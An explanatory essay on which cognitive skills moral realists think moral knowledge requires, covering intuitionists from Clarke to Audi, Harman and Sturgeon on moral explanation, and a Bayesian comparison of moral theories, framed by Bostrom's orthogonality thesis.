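# The cognitive skills that moral knowledge requires, according to moral realists

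## The question and the terms it needs

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. On this view, slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it. Most moral realists also think that people can know some of these truths, which raises the question of what a mind must be able to do to know them. Realists have proposed reasoning, reflection, perception, emotion and life experience, and they disagree about which of these matter. The question belongs to moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies whether and how anyone knows right from wrong.

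The question has also come up in work on artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Philosophers also call this instrumental rationality, or being good at reaching one's ends, whatever they are. One objection to the thesis is that perhaps any fully rational agent would comprehend the moral facts, and comprehending them would move it to act well. Bostrom replies that an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack "some faculty required for the full comprehension of the objective moral facts".

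Bostrom's argument required only that such a faculty be possible, and he did not say what it would be or claim that it exists. Philosophers had long argued about the idea. J. L. Mackie, who thought that no moral claim is true, argued in 1977 that anyone tracking moral facts would need "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition", unlike every ordinary way of knowing (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*). He meant this as a reason to give up on moral facts. Mackie thought realists were committed to such a faculty, but many realists do not believe in it.

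### What moral realists hold

On a minimal definition, moral realists think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example that "Nigel ought to keep his promise", taken at face value, reports a fact much as "Nyx is a black cat" does. A more robust definition adds that the facts are independent of what people think. This makes the question about skills hard, because all of us can be wrong about facts that do not depend on our minds, as the encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out.

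The same entry illustrates independence with a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever anyone believes about it but is worth $1000 only because people value it at that price. Robust realists hold that the wrongness of cruelty is independent of people's attitudes, as the diamond's composition is. Cruelty does involve two states of mind, pain and bad intentions. Realists can grant that an act is wrong because it hurts someone, but they deny that it is wrong because someone disapproves of it.

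Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are of a kind with the facts that the natural and social sciences study. Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts are neither identical with natural facts nor reducible to them. Natural facts are usually defined as those that scientific methods tell us about, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), after surveying the definitions, calls the matter "a bit of a muddle." The division between naturalists and non-naturalists does not exactly match the division between realists who think people learn about morality as they learn about the world in general and those who think they need something extra.

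An author's label is a poor guide to the skills that the author thinks moral knowledge requires. Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, thinks that natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, which sounds like naturalism, and some critics say that it is. He calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks that we reach moral knowledge by intuition and by adjusting our principles and judgements to each other, not by the methods of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, some philosophers who call themselves naturalists would accept that basic moral principles are self-evident, a claim more often associated with non-naturalists.

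Three groups of philosophers fall outside the question. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe anything. Error theorists, such as Mackie, think that moral claims are meant to describe something but always fail to, like claims about astrological forces. Constructivists think that there are moral facts but that these reflect commitments we already have, worked out from some standpoint such as that of a fully rational agent. Constructivists can easily accept moral knowledge, since people can know facts that depend on us, such as what diamonds cost, and some philosophers count certain versions of constructivism as realism. But the question here is how a mind could discover moral truths that do not depend on anyone's commitments, and none of the three groups faces that problem in the same form.

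The word "realist" does not fit all of the remaining authors comfortably. Crispin Wright complained that a philosopher who announces that she is a realist about ethics tells most philosophical audiences very little. John McDowell is the most important of the authors who are hard to classify. He thinks that the world contains moral features as well as those that physics describes, but he calls his aim "anti-anti-realism" and denies that moral features are wholly independent of our subjectivity. According to *Value judgements* (2004), a chapter in a book about his work, he compares them to colours, because nobody can explain what a colour is without mentioning how it looks to someone, yet colours can still be part of the world. A strict reading of the definition above might exclude him, but that would be a loss, since he takes seriously the idea that a person can see what a situation requires,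 and many clear-cut realists have borrowed from him.

### What counts as knowing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives a working definition of moral knowledge as, roughly, justified true moral belief. The person must believe the claim, the claim must be true, and the belief must have adequate support, so a lucky guess does not count. Realism alone does not guarantee that anyone has such knowledge, since a philosopher could consistently hold that there are moral facts and that nobody is ever justified in a belief about them.

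Which skills moral knowledge requires depends a good deal on how much support a belief needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* contrasts two answers. On the traditional one, a person's belief is justified only if its grounds are in her mind, or at least available to her when she reflects. David Copp, a naturalist, thinks this requirement is too strict. Most people know a dollar bill when they see one, although hardly any of them could explain the economic and political arrangements that make a piece of paper a dollar bill. Copp says their belief is justified because they form it in a reliable way.

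He thinks that at least the best of us have a similarly reliable moral sensitivity, which he divides into parts. Such a person tends to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, such as the pain of a cat that some thugs are burning alive. She also tends to draw the correct conclusion from them and to respond with suitable motivation, such as wanting to stop the thugs. She need not know why this combination leads her to the truth.

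Copp seems right that people can have moral knowledge without being able to answer a sceptic. In practice, his view may differ little from milder versions of the traditional view, since most people who think it wrong to burn a cat can say that it hurts the cat. The difference matters more for unusual minds. If reliability is enough for moral knowledge, a mind could know moral truths with very little insight into them, and fewer skills would be required.

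Some moral knowledge may be know-how rather than belief. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, describes a view on which it resembles knowing a language. A brave person can respond well to danger, and a fluent speaker can produce grammatical sentences, without being able to state a rule. Sayre-McCord agrees that much moral knowledge is like this, but gives two reasons why not all of it can be. First, many people think morality calls for doing the right thing because we recognise that it is right, and recognising this means knowing *that* something is so. Second, we cannot say which abilities count as moral know-how unless we already know which responses are good.

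### Necessary, sufficient, helpful, moving

Claims about moral knowledge and intelligence often run four questions together:

- Which skills are necessary, so that a mind without them could not have moral knowledge?
- Which are sufficient, so that a mind with them, given ordinary information, would need nothing more?
- Which merely help, as a good memory helps a historian?
- Does knowing a moral fact move the knower to act on it?

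Bostrom's remark about a missing faculty concerns whether instrumental rationality is sufficient for moral knowledge. His imagined agent has as much instrumental rationality as anyone could want and still does not fully comprehend the moral facts. This does not show whether instrumental rationality is necessary, though some of it probably is, if only because a creature that could not reason about what leads to what would have trouble forming beliefs about promises or harm. Evidence about people tends to show what helps rather than what is necessary. If people with some emotional deficit made worse moral judgements, that would be a reason to think that emotion helps humans judge well, but it would take a further argument to show that every possible mind needs it.

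Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation or reason to do it. The version about motivation is the stronger one. Its defenders suspect that someone who calls a thing good but is not at all drawn to it is insincere or does not understand the word "good". Realists who reject this version answer that such a person may be badly depressed, weak-willed or evil. Some of them keep the weaker version and say that the person's judgement is real, and that she has a reason to act or is irrational if she remains unmoved.

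David Hume's views on motivation supply an argument against moral knowledge that realists have to answer. If there is moral knowledge, some moral judgements are beliefs. But moral judgements always give some motivation by themselves, whereas beliefs motivate only in combination with a desire. So moral judgements are not beliefs, and there is no moral knowledge. The argument is valid, so a realist who believes in moral knowledge has to deny either that moral judgements always motivate by themselves or that beliefs never do.

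The choice also affects the other questions. If judging that lying is wrong necessarily brings some reluctance to lie, a mind incapable of reluctance could not make that judgement, so moral knowledge would require a capacity for motivation. If the strong version is false, a mind might know that a lie is wrong and tell it without any reluctance.

### A doctor considers a lie

Suppose a patient is having an operation in the morning. She is frightened and asks her doctor whether it is dangerous. It is somewhat dangerous, but the doctor could say that it is entirely safe, and she would calm down and sleep.

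The case is an old one. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, observed that most people would not hesitate to speak falsely to an invalid if that seemed the only way to spare him a dangerous shock. He was reporting common sense, and a realist will want to know whether common sense is correct. To find out, the doctor has several things to do:

1. Forecast the effects of lying and of telling the truth.
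2. Notice what matters in the situation.
3. Grasp that deceit counts against an act.
4. Weigh that against the patient's fear and whatever else matters.
5. Reach a verdict about what to do.

The list is a way of asking where each skill is used. Doctors may go through its items in a different order, or several at once.

Skill at prediction helps a doctor forecast an action's effects, such as whether the patient will sleep, whether she would find out, and whether she would trust her doctors afterwards. On some theories this forecasting is an enormous job. G. E. Moore argued in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that to show that an action is a duty, one would have to know everything it would affect "throughout an infinite future", and the same for every alternative. No human doctor can know all that, though a better predictor would get closer. Moore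 said one must also know how much value the action and its effects have, which even a complete forecast would not show.

Sayre-McCord generalises the point. However we learn the non-moral facts, including the effects of our actions, we need a further account of how we know that those facts make an act right or wrong. This seems to hold even for theories on which value simply is pleasure. If such a theory is true, a doctor who can predict how much pleasure each option would produce can work out how much value it would have, but she must first know that value is pleasure, and she does not seem able to learn that by predicting pleasures. Whether she could learn it through some broader kind of empirical inquiry is one of the main disputes between naturalists and their critics.

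Noticing depends partly on the ability to predict people. Perhaps the patient asks because she wants to telephone her estranged son tonight if there is a real chance that she will die. A doctor who is good at predicting people is more likely to guess this. But recognizing it as a reason to tell her the truth seems to require something more, which some realists compare to perception.

It is even harder to see how a forecast would help someone grasp that deceit counts against an act. Even if the patient sleeps soundly, recovers, and never learns that her doctor lied, one can still ask whether the deceit counted against what the doctor did. Some realists say that anyone who adequately understands what deceit is can see that it did. Others think the answer depends on what lying does to people and to the trust between them.

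The doctor has to judge how much each consideration matters before weighing them becomes arithmetic. An example that Bostrom takes from Derek Parfit shows that someone can predict well but weigh badly. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. His forecasts are accurate and he plans well, so by Bostrom's definition he can be highly intelligent. Parfit still thought him irrational, because he gives no weight to something that plainly deserves it. Similarly, a doctor could predict the effects of a lie accurately but give no weight to the fact that it deceives the patient.

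That leaves the verdict, where success at predicting people's judgments is easily mistaken for success at judging what is right. A very good predictor might always know what a panel of experienced doctors would decide about this patient. If the panel is usually right, the prediction is useful, and perhaps it even gives the predictor some second-hand moral knowledge. But if realism is true, the whole panel could be mistaken about the lie, and a predictor with no other way of judging could not tell.

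## Intuitionists on understanding and reflection

When the doctor grasps that deceit counts against what she is thinking of doing, she does not seem to infer this from anything more basic. Ethical intuitionists accept that she does not. They are moral realists who think we know some moral truths without inferring them from other claims, and most of them attribute this knowledge to reason rather than to the senses or feelings. Most have also been non-naturalists.

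Philosophers usually use "intuition" for a state in which a claim seems true on reflection, without any argument for it, rather than for a hunch. For example, it seems true to many people that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Intuitionists think that some claims about right and wrong seem true in the same way, and that people can know them this way.

### Clarke, Price and Prichard

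Samuel Clarke, writing in 1706, argued against Thomas Hobbes, who had traced our duties to a social contract. Clarke thought that some ways of behaving are fitting and others unfitting before anyone makes a contract, and that this is why we ought to keep the contracts we make. As Bedke recounts in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Clarke called these truths self-evident and thought that what is fitting appears so to the understandings of all intelligent beings. This ties moral knowledge very closely to intelligence. But people do doubt these truths, and Clarke allowed that stupidity, corruption or perverseness might be the cause. Only stupidity is a lack of intelligence, so if corruption can keep someone from seeing a self-evident truth, seeing it takes something besides intelligence.

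Half a century later, Richard Price argued against Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, who thought that moral judgement comes from feeling. Price thought that the ideas of right and wrong are simple, so either the senses or the understanding must supply them directly. If right and wrong are real features of actions, the senses cannot supply these ideas, since we have no sensation of wrongness, so the understanding must. Price granted that feelings often accompany moral judgements, but he held that we approve of an act because we see that it is right. If so, a being that had never felt approval might still see which acts were right. But the argument assumes that rightness is a real feature of actions, which his opponents denied.

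H. A. Prichard (1912) compared moral knowledge to geometry. We recognise directly that a three-sided figure must have three angles, and Prichard thought we recognise a particular obligation just as directly, without any premise about the good the act will do. On this view, the doctor could recognise what she owes this patient tonight without first knowing a general principle about deceit.

### Sidgwick's tests

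People have felt certain of a great many moral claims that were false, so an intuitionist needs some way of telling real intuitions from impostors. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick set four conditions that an apparently self-evident proposition must meet before we can have the highest degree of certainty about it:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection confirms that it is self-evident.
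3. It is consistent with everything else that one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it whose judgement one has no more reason to distrust than one's own.

For Sidgwick, reflection largely means finding out where a conviction comes from. People mistake strong feelings and customs for intuitions, and they tend to call desirable whatever they desire. Sidgwick observed that his contemporaries could often see what was polite at a glance, as clearly as they saw what was right, and had to think before they noticed that etiquette has no authority except the custom of polite society. He suspected that everyone's moral code contains some rules that also rest only on custom.

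Sidgwick concluded that most of common-sense morality fails the tests. Nearly everyone agrees that we ought to tell the truth, but they disagree about exactly what this requires, such as whether we must tell it to a frightened patient on the night before her operation. One can add exceptions until the rule settles such cases, but it is then too complicated to look self-evident. He found the same problem in one rule after another.

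He still hoped for what he called "real ethical axioms", since he thought a philosopher should tell people what they ought to think rather than what they do think. The axioms he found were very abstract. One was that everyone's good matters equally, and another that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not merely at part of it. Together with further claims about what is good, these led him to utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce as much happiness as we can.

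Sidgwick's tests call for skills that are useful in any subject: defining terms, checking for consistency, noticing one's own biases, and taking account of people who disagree. Derek Parfit, whom Dabbagh (2018) quotes in *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence*, stressed that Sidgwick did not mean any special faculty when he called moral knowledge intuitive. *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton 2010) describes a dispute over whether self-evidence was the basis of Sidgwick's method. John Rawls thought that Sidgwick defended utilitarianism by showing that it fits common-sense morality better than its rivals, while Peter Singer thought that Sidgwick relied on self-evident propositions.

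If Singer is right, moral knowledge requires more than applying the tests, because they only help us discard bad intuitions. A person could be precise, consistent and open to correction and still have nothing to test, if no moral claim ever seemed true to her.

### Moore and Ross on prediction and judgement

G. E. Moore gave prediction a large role because he thought that whether an act is right depends on its effects, and he worried about having to trace them through an infinite future. He thought that we know by intuition which things are good in themselves. *The Right and the Good* (Ross 1930) takes Moore to hold that we also apprehend directly, without proof, that the right act is whichever produces the most good. On this reading, even a perfect predictor would need intuition to know what is good and to know that she ought to produce as much of it as she can.

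W. D. Ross thought that Moore had left out much of what makes acts right. When an ordinary person keeps a promise, he is usually thinking about the past, when he made it, not about the total consequences of keeping it. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001, with all other effects equal. Moore's theory implies that one should break the promise. Ross doubted that anyone who reflected on this would find it self-evident.

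A utilitarian can reply that the other effects are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens trust and breaking them weakens it. Ross answered by supposing that keeping the promise does x units of good by strengthening trust, and breaking it does y units of harm by weakening trust. Keeping it is then worth 1,000 + x. Suppose also that breaking it would do the other person an immediate good of 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as you like. After subtracting the harm to trust, breaking the promise is worth 1,000 + x + z, so the theory still requires breaking it for the sake of z. Ross also imagined two dying men alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping it could not affect anyone's general confidence in promises, but it seems that he should still keep it.

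Ross concluded that there are several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties. One ought to fulfil a prima facie duty unless another moral consideration outweighs it. His provisional list had seven: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. Telling the truth comes under fidelity, because Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie.

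Ross considered these principles self-evident, but he thought they become evident to us only when we have reached "sufficient mental maturity" and given them enough attention. He compared the process to learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, and then that the same is true of balls on a wire. By reflecting on such cases, she comes to see that it is the nature of two and two to make four. In the same way, we first see that there is something right about keeping particular promises, and later see that this is true of keeping any promise. We do not reach the principle by calculating how often it was right to keep a promise.

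Ross seems to set different standards for mental maturity in different places. When he describes the step from cases to principles, he speaks of maturity "to think in general terms", which any capable abstract thinker would have. Elsewhere he calls the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of science, and describes these convictions as the product of many generations of reflection. This suggests that a good moral education matters too, and an excellent abstract thinker could lack one.

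The doctor cannot work out whether to lie from the principles alone. Lying would break her implicit promise to the patient but spare the patient a bad night. Ross thought that our beliefs about what to do in such a case are only ever probable opinions. They are not self-evident, and they do not follow from the principles, because no further principle fixes how much each duty weighs. He compared this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. We do not deduce from these respects how beautiful the poem is on the whole. Ross quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception, and he thought this perception highly fallible.

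He thought Moore could not avoid the problem either. If one act would produce knowledge and another pleasure, Moore has to rely on an opinion that one good is greater, and he has no principle to derive it from.

Prediction still matters on Ross's theory. The duties to help people and not to harm them concern the effects of what we do, and almost any act will eventually affect people in ways we cannot foresee. Ross therefore said there is much truth in describing the right act as a fortunate one. A superb forecaster would need less luck, but she would still have to judge how much a promise weighs against the suffering she foresees.

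### Defining self-evidence

In 1936, C. D. Broad described a self-evident proposition as one that "a rational being of sufficient insight and intelligence" could see to be true by inspecting it and reflecting on its terms. If by "insight" he meant just a high degree of intelligence, any sufficiently intelligent being could learn the basic moral truths by thinking about them. If he meant something else, a highly intelligent being could fail to see them however long it reflected.

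Recent intuitionists define self-evidence in terms of understanding. According to Robert Audi, whose definition Bedke calls the standard one, a proposition is self-evident if it is true, adequately understanding it is enough to justify someone in believing it, and anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. Russ Shafer-Landau's definition is similar but also requires the person to consider the proposition attentively. He specifies that she need consider only that proposition, so her justification does not come from other premises.

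Suppose the doctor considers the claim that if an act would deceive someone, that counts against it. On Audi's account, as Dabbagh explains it, she needs at least two abilities to understand this claim adequately. She must be able to tell which cases it applies to and to see some of what follows from it. For example, she might realise that it applies to a true but misleading answer, and that it does not imply that every lie is wrong. If her understanding is adequate, she is justified in believing the claim, whether or not she believes it. If she believes it on the basis of this understanding, she knows it. She does not need to be able to argue for it or to have heard of self-evidence.

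Audi's account of self-evidence makes it easier to explain why people disagree. Price thought people need only understand a self-evident proposition to assent to it, whereas Audi thinks they can understand it and still not believe it. He also denies that self-evident truths must be obvious. One of his examples, which may take a moment's thought, is that if there have never been siblings, there have never been first cousins. He distinguishes "hard" self-evidence, common in logic and mathematics, from the "soft" kind, and puts Ross's principles of duty near the soft end. Appreciating them takes reflection, a person can resist believing them, and new considerations can undermine her justification for believing them. Audi therefore thinks Ross made too much of the comparison with mathematics.

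### Understanding and seeming

In *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, Stratton-Lake (2016) rejects Audi's account, which he had followed for some time. He came to find it odd that understanding a claim could justify believing it. If you asked someone why she believes that pleasure is better than agony, the answer "Because I understand it" would surprise you.

Stratton-Lake's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of truth. "Vixens are female" is true because of what "vixen" means. Philosophers call truths of this kind analytic and all other truths synthetic. Stratton-Lake allows that understanding may justify belief in an analytic truth, since to understand it is to grasp the meaning that makes it true. But he argues that something can justify belief in a synthetic claim only if it is evidence for the claim, meaning that it makes the claim more likely to be true. Understanding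 a claim is not evidence for it, and we understand plenty of false claims. So understanding cannot justify belief in synthetic claims, which include the moral principles that intuitionists care about.

Michael Huemer defends a general principle he calls phenomenal conservatism, on which a claim's seeming true is what justifies believing it. If something seems to you to be the case, and you believe it on that basis, you have some justification for believing it, though other considerations can defeat that justification. The principle covers sight and memory as well as moral intuition.

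A seeming is not a belief. It still seems to Stratton-Lake that there are more natural numbers than even numbers, although he knows there are not. Similarly, someone convinced by utilitarian arguments may still have the intuition that it is wrong to kill a healthy person and use his organs to save five others. Some philosophers think the seemings involved in ethics are emotional, but Huemer and Stratton-Lake think they are intellectual.

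Stratton-Lake concludes that intuitionists should stop relying on the notion of self-evidence, because intuitions provide all the justification. He thinks understanding still matters, because an intuition can justify a claim only if it comes at least partly from understanding that claim. He borrows an example in which a brain implant makes a claim seem true to someone who does not understand it well. In his view, this would not improve her reasons for believing the claim at all.

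Audi holds that anyone who adequately understands a basic moral principle is already justified in believing it. If Stratton-Lake is right, skill at understanding is not enough. Someone could understand the principle perfectly well and still have no justification for believing it, because it did not strike them as true.

The appeal to seemings also has problems. Bedke points out that, by Huemer's principle, even someone deceived about everything by an evil demon would be justified in trusting how things seemed to her. She would not have knowledge, so knowledge must require a better connection to the facts. Huemer worries that culture, evolution, self-interest and emotion distort many moral intuitions. He has more confidence in formal ones, such as the intuition about A, B and C, but a person who trusted only those would learn nothing about lying.

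### Intuition as a social practice

In 2020, John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offered a different reason to trust moral intuitions. They argue that these intuitions are the products of a cognitive practice, with social elements, that is in good working order. According to *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?* (Backes, Eklund and Michaelson 2023), a practice is in good working order if a community has engaged in it widely over time and it has become second nature, if people have sophisticated ways of criticising its results, if it helps them succeed, or apparently succeed, in practical and theoretical projects, and if its results largely fit with each other and with those of other practices in good order.

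Someone with an odd moral intuition can ask other people about it, check it against her other intuitions, make sure she is not tired or angry, and consider what a person she admires would think. Bengson and his co-authors say that moral intuition helps people develop good character, which helps them sustain loving relationships and earn trust.

Backes and colleagues doubt that the social conditions make any difference. They imagine a scientist, Albert, who has developed a reliable method for identifying coronavirus strains and shared it only with his laboratory, where everyone still has to use a checklist. The method would not become more trustworthy if it spread or became second nature, and people might get sloppier. The other conditions do not seem to guarantee a connection with the truth either. A moral monster could have perfectly consistent intuitions, and astrologers can be sober and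 admire exemplars. Loving relationships are valuable, but it is not clear that they are a sign of accurate moral beliefs in the way that control over nature is some sign of an accurate scientific theory.

They add that even a practice that once worked well may fail in new conditions. We probably learned to think about responsibility when our actions had direct and visible effects on other people, so intuitions may be a poor guide to whether it is wrong to take a flight that makes a tiny contribution to climate change.

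In a 2023 reply, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau defended their claim that social factors make moral intuitions more credible against worries about reliability and about the conditions in which the practice works. The article *Cooperative Intuitionism* also uses the social nature of moral inquiry to defend intuitionism. In its version, some of our non-inferential moral beliefs depend on experience and others do not.

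The case of Albert seems to show that popularity and habit add nothing by themselves. It is less convincing as an argument that other people do not matter, because Albert's colleagues could catch mistakes he had missed. Sidgwick had already given a similar reason for caring about disagreement, which is that if two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. A solitary thinker could perhaps know basic moral truths, but she would have fewer ways of discovering her mistakes. A further question is why people's intuitions should track independent moral facts in the first place. The evolutionary debunking argument makes this question more pressing, because it holds that evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth.

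### Whether adequate understanding is a skill

Sarah McGrath has questioned whether understanding a substantive moral claim is enough to justify believing it. Her example, which Bedke quotes, is the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Most people find this obvious, but someone could understand it perfectly and not be justified in believing it, presumably because he might never have heard that smoking is bad for you.

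Intuitionists can accept this example, because the claim about smoking depends on medical facts. They can say that only something more basic is self-evident, such as that harming someone counts against an act. The objection is more worrying when applied to basic claims. Ross thought it self-evident that having made a promise counts in favour of keeping it, apart from the consequences. Moore presumably understood this claim, but he thought that only the consequences matter. Stratton-Lake says that neither Sidgwick nor Moore showed a lack of understanding in rejecting principles of this kind.

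Audi could say that Moore was justified in believing Ross's principle but did not believe it. This is consistent, but it is hard to see what Moore's justification would have been, since he had thought carefully about the principle and was not persuaded. An intuitionist might say instead that Moore did not adequately understand the principle. But if the only sign of adequate understanding is agreeing with Ross, then it is circular to explain moral knowledge by adequate understanding. Ross admitted that he could not prove that promises create obligations and could only ask readers who said they did not know this to reflect again.

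If adequate understanding is a skill, there should be a way to tell whether a person has it without first checking whether her moral views are correct. The two abilities Audi mentions can be checked this way, but they do not seem to be enough for adequate understanding. The person imagined earlier can predict what a panel of experienced doctors would decide about any lie. She could apply the claim about deceit to the same cases they do, and draw the same inferences from it, without seeing that deceit counts against anything.

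Audi has also suggested that the concept of a moral reason contains the concept of avoiding causing pain, so that anyone who fully grasped the first could come to see the connection. Bedke objects that this treats too many disagreements as conceptual mistakes. Someone who denies that vixens are female does not know what a vixen is, but someone who rejects a moral principle after years of study does not seem to be making that kind of mistake, even if they are wrong.

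The best reply is that understanding involves more than sorting cases and drawing inferences.

Audi (2019) describes adequate understanding as a direct apprehension of what makes a claim true. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau develop a similar idea from Price. They think that by reflecting on what it is to protect one's children from lethal danger, a person can see that there is strong moral reason to do it. Perhaps a person could identify every case of deceit without seeing why deceit counts against an act, just as a student can recite every step of a proof without seeing why the conclusion follows.

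We cannot describe mathematical insight without mentioning mathematics, yet some people plainly have more of it than others. So it is no objection to moral insight that we cannot describe it without mentioning moral truths. We can also test for moral insight indirectly, by asking whether someone judges well in cases that nobody disputes, and whether she notices relevant differences that other people missed but accept once she points them out. If she does, we have some reason to take her seriously about a disputed case.

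This reply makes it plausible that adequate understanding could be a real skill. But the undisputed cases are moral judgements too, so the test helps only people who already agree about a good deal. Ross also had no proof to offer for his principles, whereas a mathematician can back up a surprising insight with one. And intelligence is probably not enough for the skill, though Clarke's remark about all intelligent beings might suggest it is. Moore and Ross were both intelligent, and both reflected at length on whether promises matter apart from their consequences, but they reached opposite conclusions, so at least one of them failed to see the truth.

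## Naturalists on observation, explanation and prediction

Moore and Ross could not settle by reflection whether promises matter apart from their consequences. When reflection does not settle a dispute between two scientists, they look for an observation that would favour one of their views. Naturalist realists think that moral inquiry can work in much the same way, so they give prediction and other scientific skills a larger role than other realists do. The best-known objection to them is Gilbert Harman's argument that moral facts make no difference to what anyone observes.

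### Harman and Sturgeon on the burning cat

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and Observation*, accepted that people test moral principles against cases. For example, the principle that we should always let one person die rather than five seems right when a doctor can treat either one badly injured patient or five others, but wrong when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. But someone who considers these cases is only comparing the principle with her feelings about imagined examples. Physicists also use thought experiments, but they can run real experiments too.

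Harman also accepted that we can see that something is wrong. Someone who rounds a corner and finds children setting fire to a cat can see that they are acting wrongly without having to work it out. She sees it because she already has moral beliefs, but Harman still counted this as observation, since all observation depends on what the observer believes. She has to know something about children, cats and fire even to see that children are burning a cat.

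Harman thought that science and ethics differ in what explains an observation. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton", the best explanation of his thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well by themselves, it would be no evidence for a proton. Harman thought this was the situation of an onlooker who sees children burning a cat and judges that they are acting wrongly. To explain her judgement, we need to mention the fire and her moral sensibility, but we do not need to assume that burning the cat is wrong. Even if the children burned it *because* it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did.

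Numbers cannot affect our senses either, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, which gives us indirect evidence for it. Harman could find no comparable use for moral principles.

Nicholas Sturgeon (1985), in *Moral Explanations*, replied that moral facts do explain things. One of his examples, according to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), is Midshipman Woodworth, whose job was to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Woodworth's conduct makes sense once you know that he was "no damned good". Another example is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America, which Sturgeon thought helps to explain why widespread opposition to slavery arose when and where it did.

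Sturgeon also proposed a test. If a moral fact is irrelevant to an observation, we would have made the same observation even if the moral fact had been different. But if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been tormenting the cat, and the onlooker would not have thought they were acting wrongly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that Sturgeon assumed the moral facts could not have been different unless some natural facts had also been different.

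Harman might instead have been asking what the onlooker would have thought if the children had done exactly what they did, but it had not been wrong. The onlooker would presumably still have thought it wrong. Sturgeon granted this, but pointed out that the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think she had seen a proton.

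Sturgeon's test seems too generous to establish realism. Leiter (2001) argues that it is not enough for moral facts to be relevant to an explanation. Realists usually say we should believe in whatever figures in the *best* explanation of our experience. A historian could say that Woodworth was vain, indecisive and indifferent to the people he was supposed to help, and it is hard to see what calling him "no damned good" would add.

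Sturgeon answered that being no damned good consists in having those traits. He compared this to the fact that water is H2O, which people discovered by investigation and could in principle turn out to be wrong about. This would make Woodworth's badness as real a cause as his vanity. But it also means that someone has to discover that these traits make a person bad, and Sturgeon's examples do not show how.

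### The dispute in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which tells us how far evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis, makes the dispute more exact. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E, the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. P(E | H), which statisticians call the likelihood, is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. To compare two hypotheses, we write the rule out for each and divide one by the other. P(E) cancels, leaving:

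P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

So the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose someone has met Woodworth a few times and thinks the odds are 7 to 3 that he has a bad character. She then hears that he has not gone through with the rescue. She thinks the probability of this is 0.6 if his character is bad and 0.2 if it is good. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the new odds are 21 to 3, or 7 to 1. Her confidence that he has a bad character should rise from 70% to 87.5%.

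Now suppose she is deciding between Moore's theory and Ross's, and thinks the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of Moore's. She watches Ross's two dying men, and the one who made the promise keeps it. The theories disagree about whether the promise gave him a reason apart from its effects, but neither bears on whether he would keep it. If she thinks the probability that he would keep it is 0.6 on one theory, she should think the same on the other. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds remain 7 to 3.

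More observations of this kind would not change the odds, because each multiplies them by 1. Even if she could predict everything that would ever happen to everyone, the odds would still be 7 to 3.

The probabilities here measure an investigator's confidence. She does not know which theory is true, and she can ask whether either gives her more reason to expect what she sees. She can do this even if basic moral principles are necessarily true if they are true at all, and even if it therefore makes no sense to ask what would happen if a true one were false.

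Sturgeon and Harman were in effect comparing different hypotheses. Sturgeon compares a bad Woodworth with a good one, who would have had different traits and would probably have acted differently. Harman can hold Woodworth's traits fixed and ask whether they are bad. The likelihoods differ in Sturgeon's comparison but seem to be equal in Harman's.

Sturgeon's point about the physicist does not quite remove this difference. A physicist who doubts that the trail came from a proton can put the chamber in a magnetic field and check whether the trail bends as a proton's should. Rival physical theories usually lead to different predictions about some possible observation, but it is hard to think of an observation that Moore and Ross would have predicted differently.

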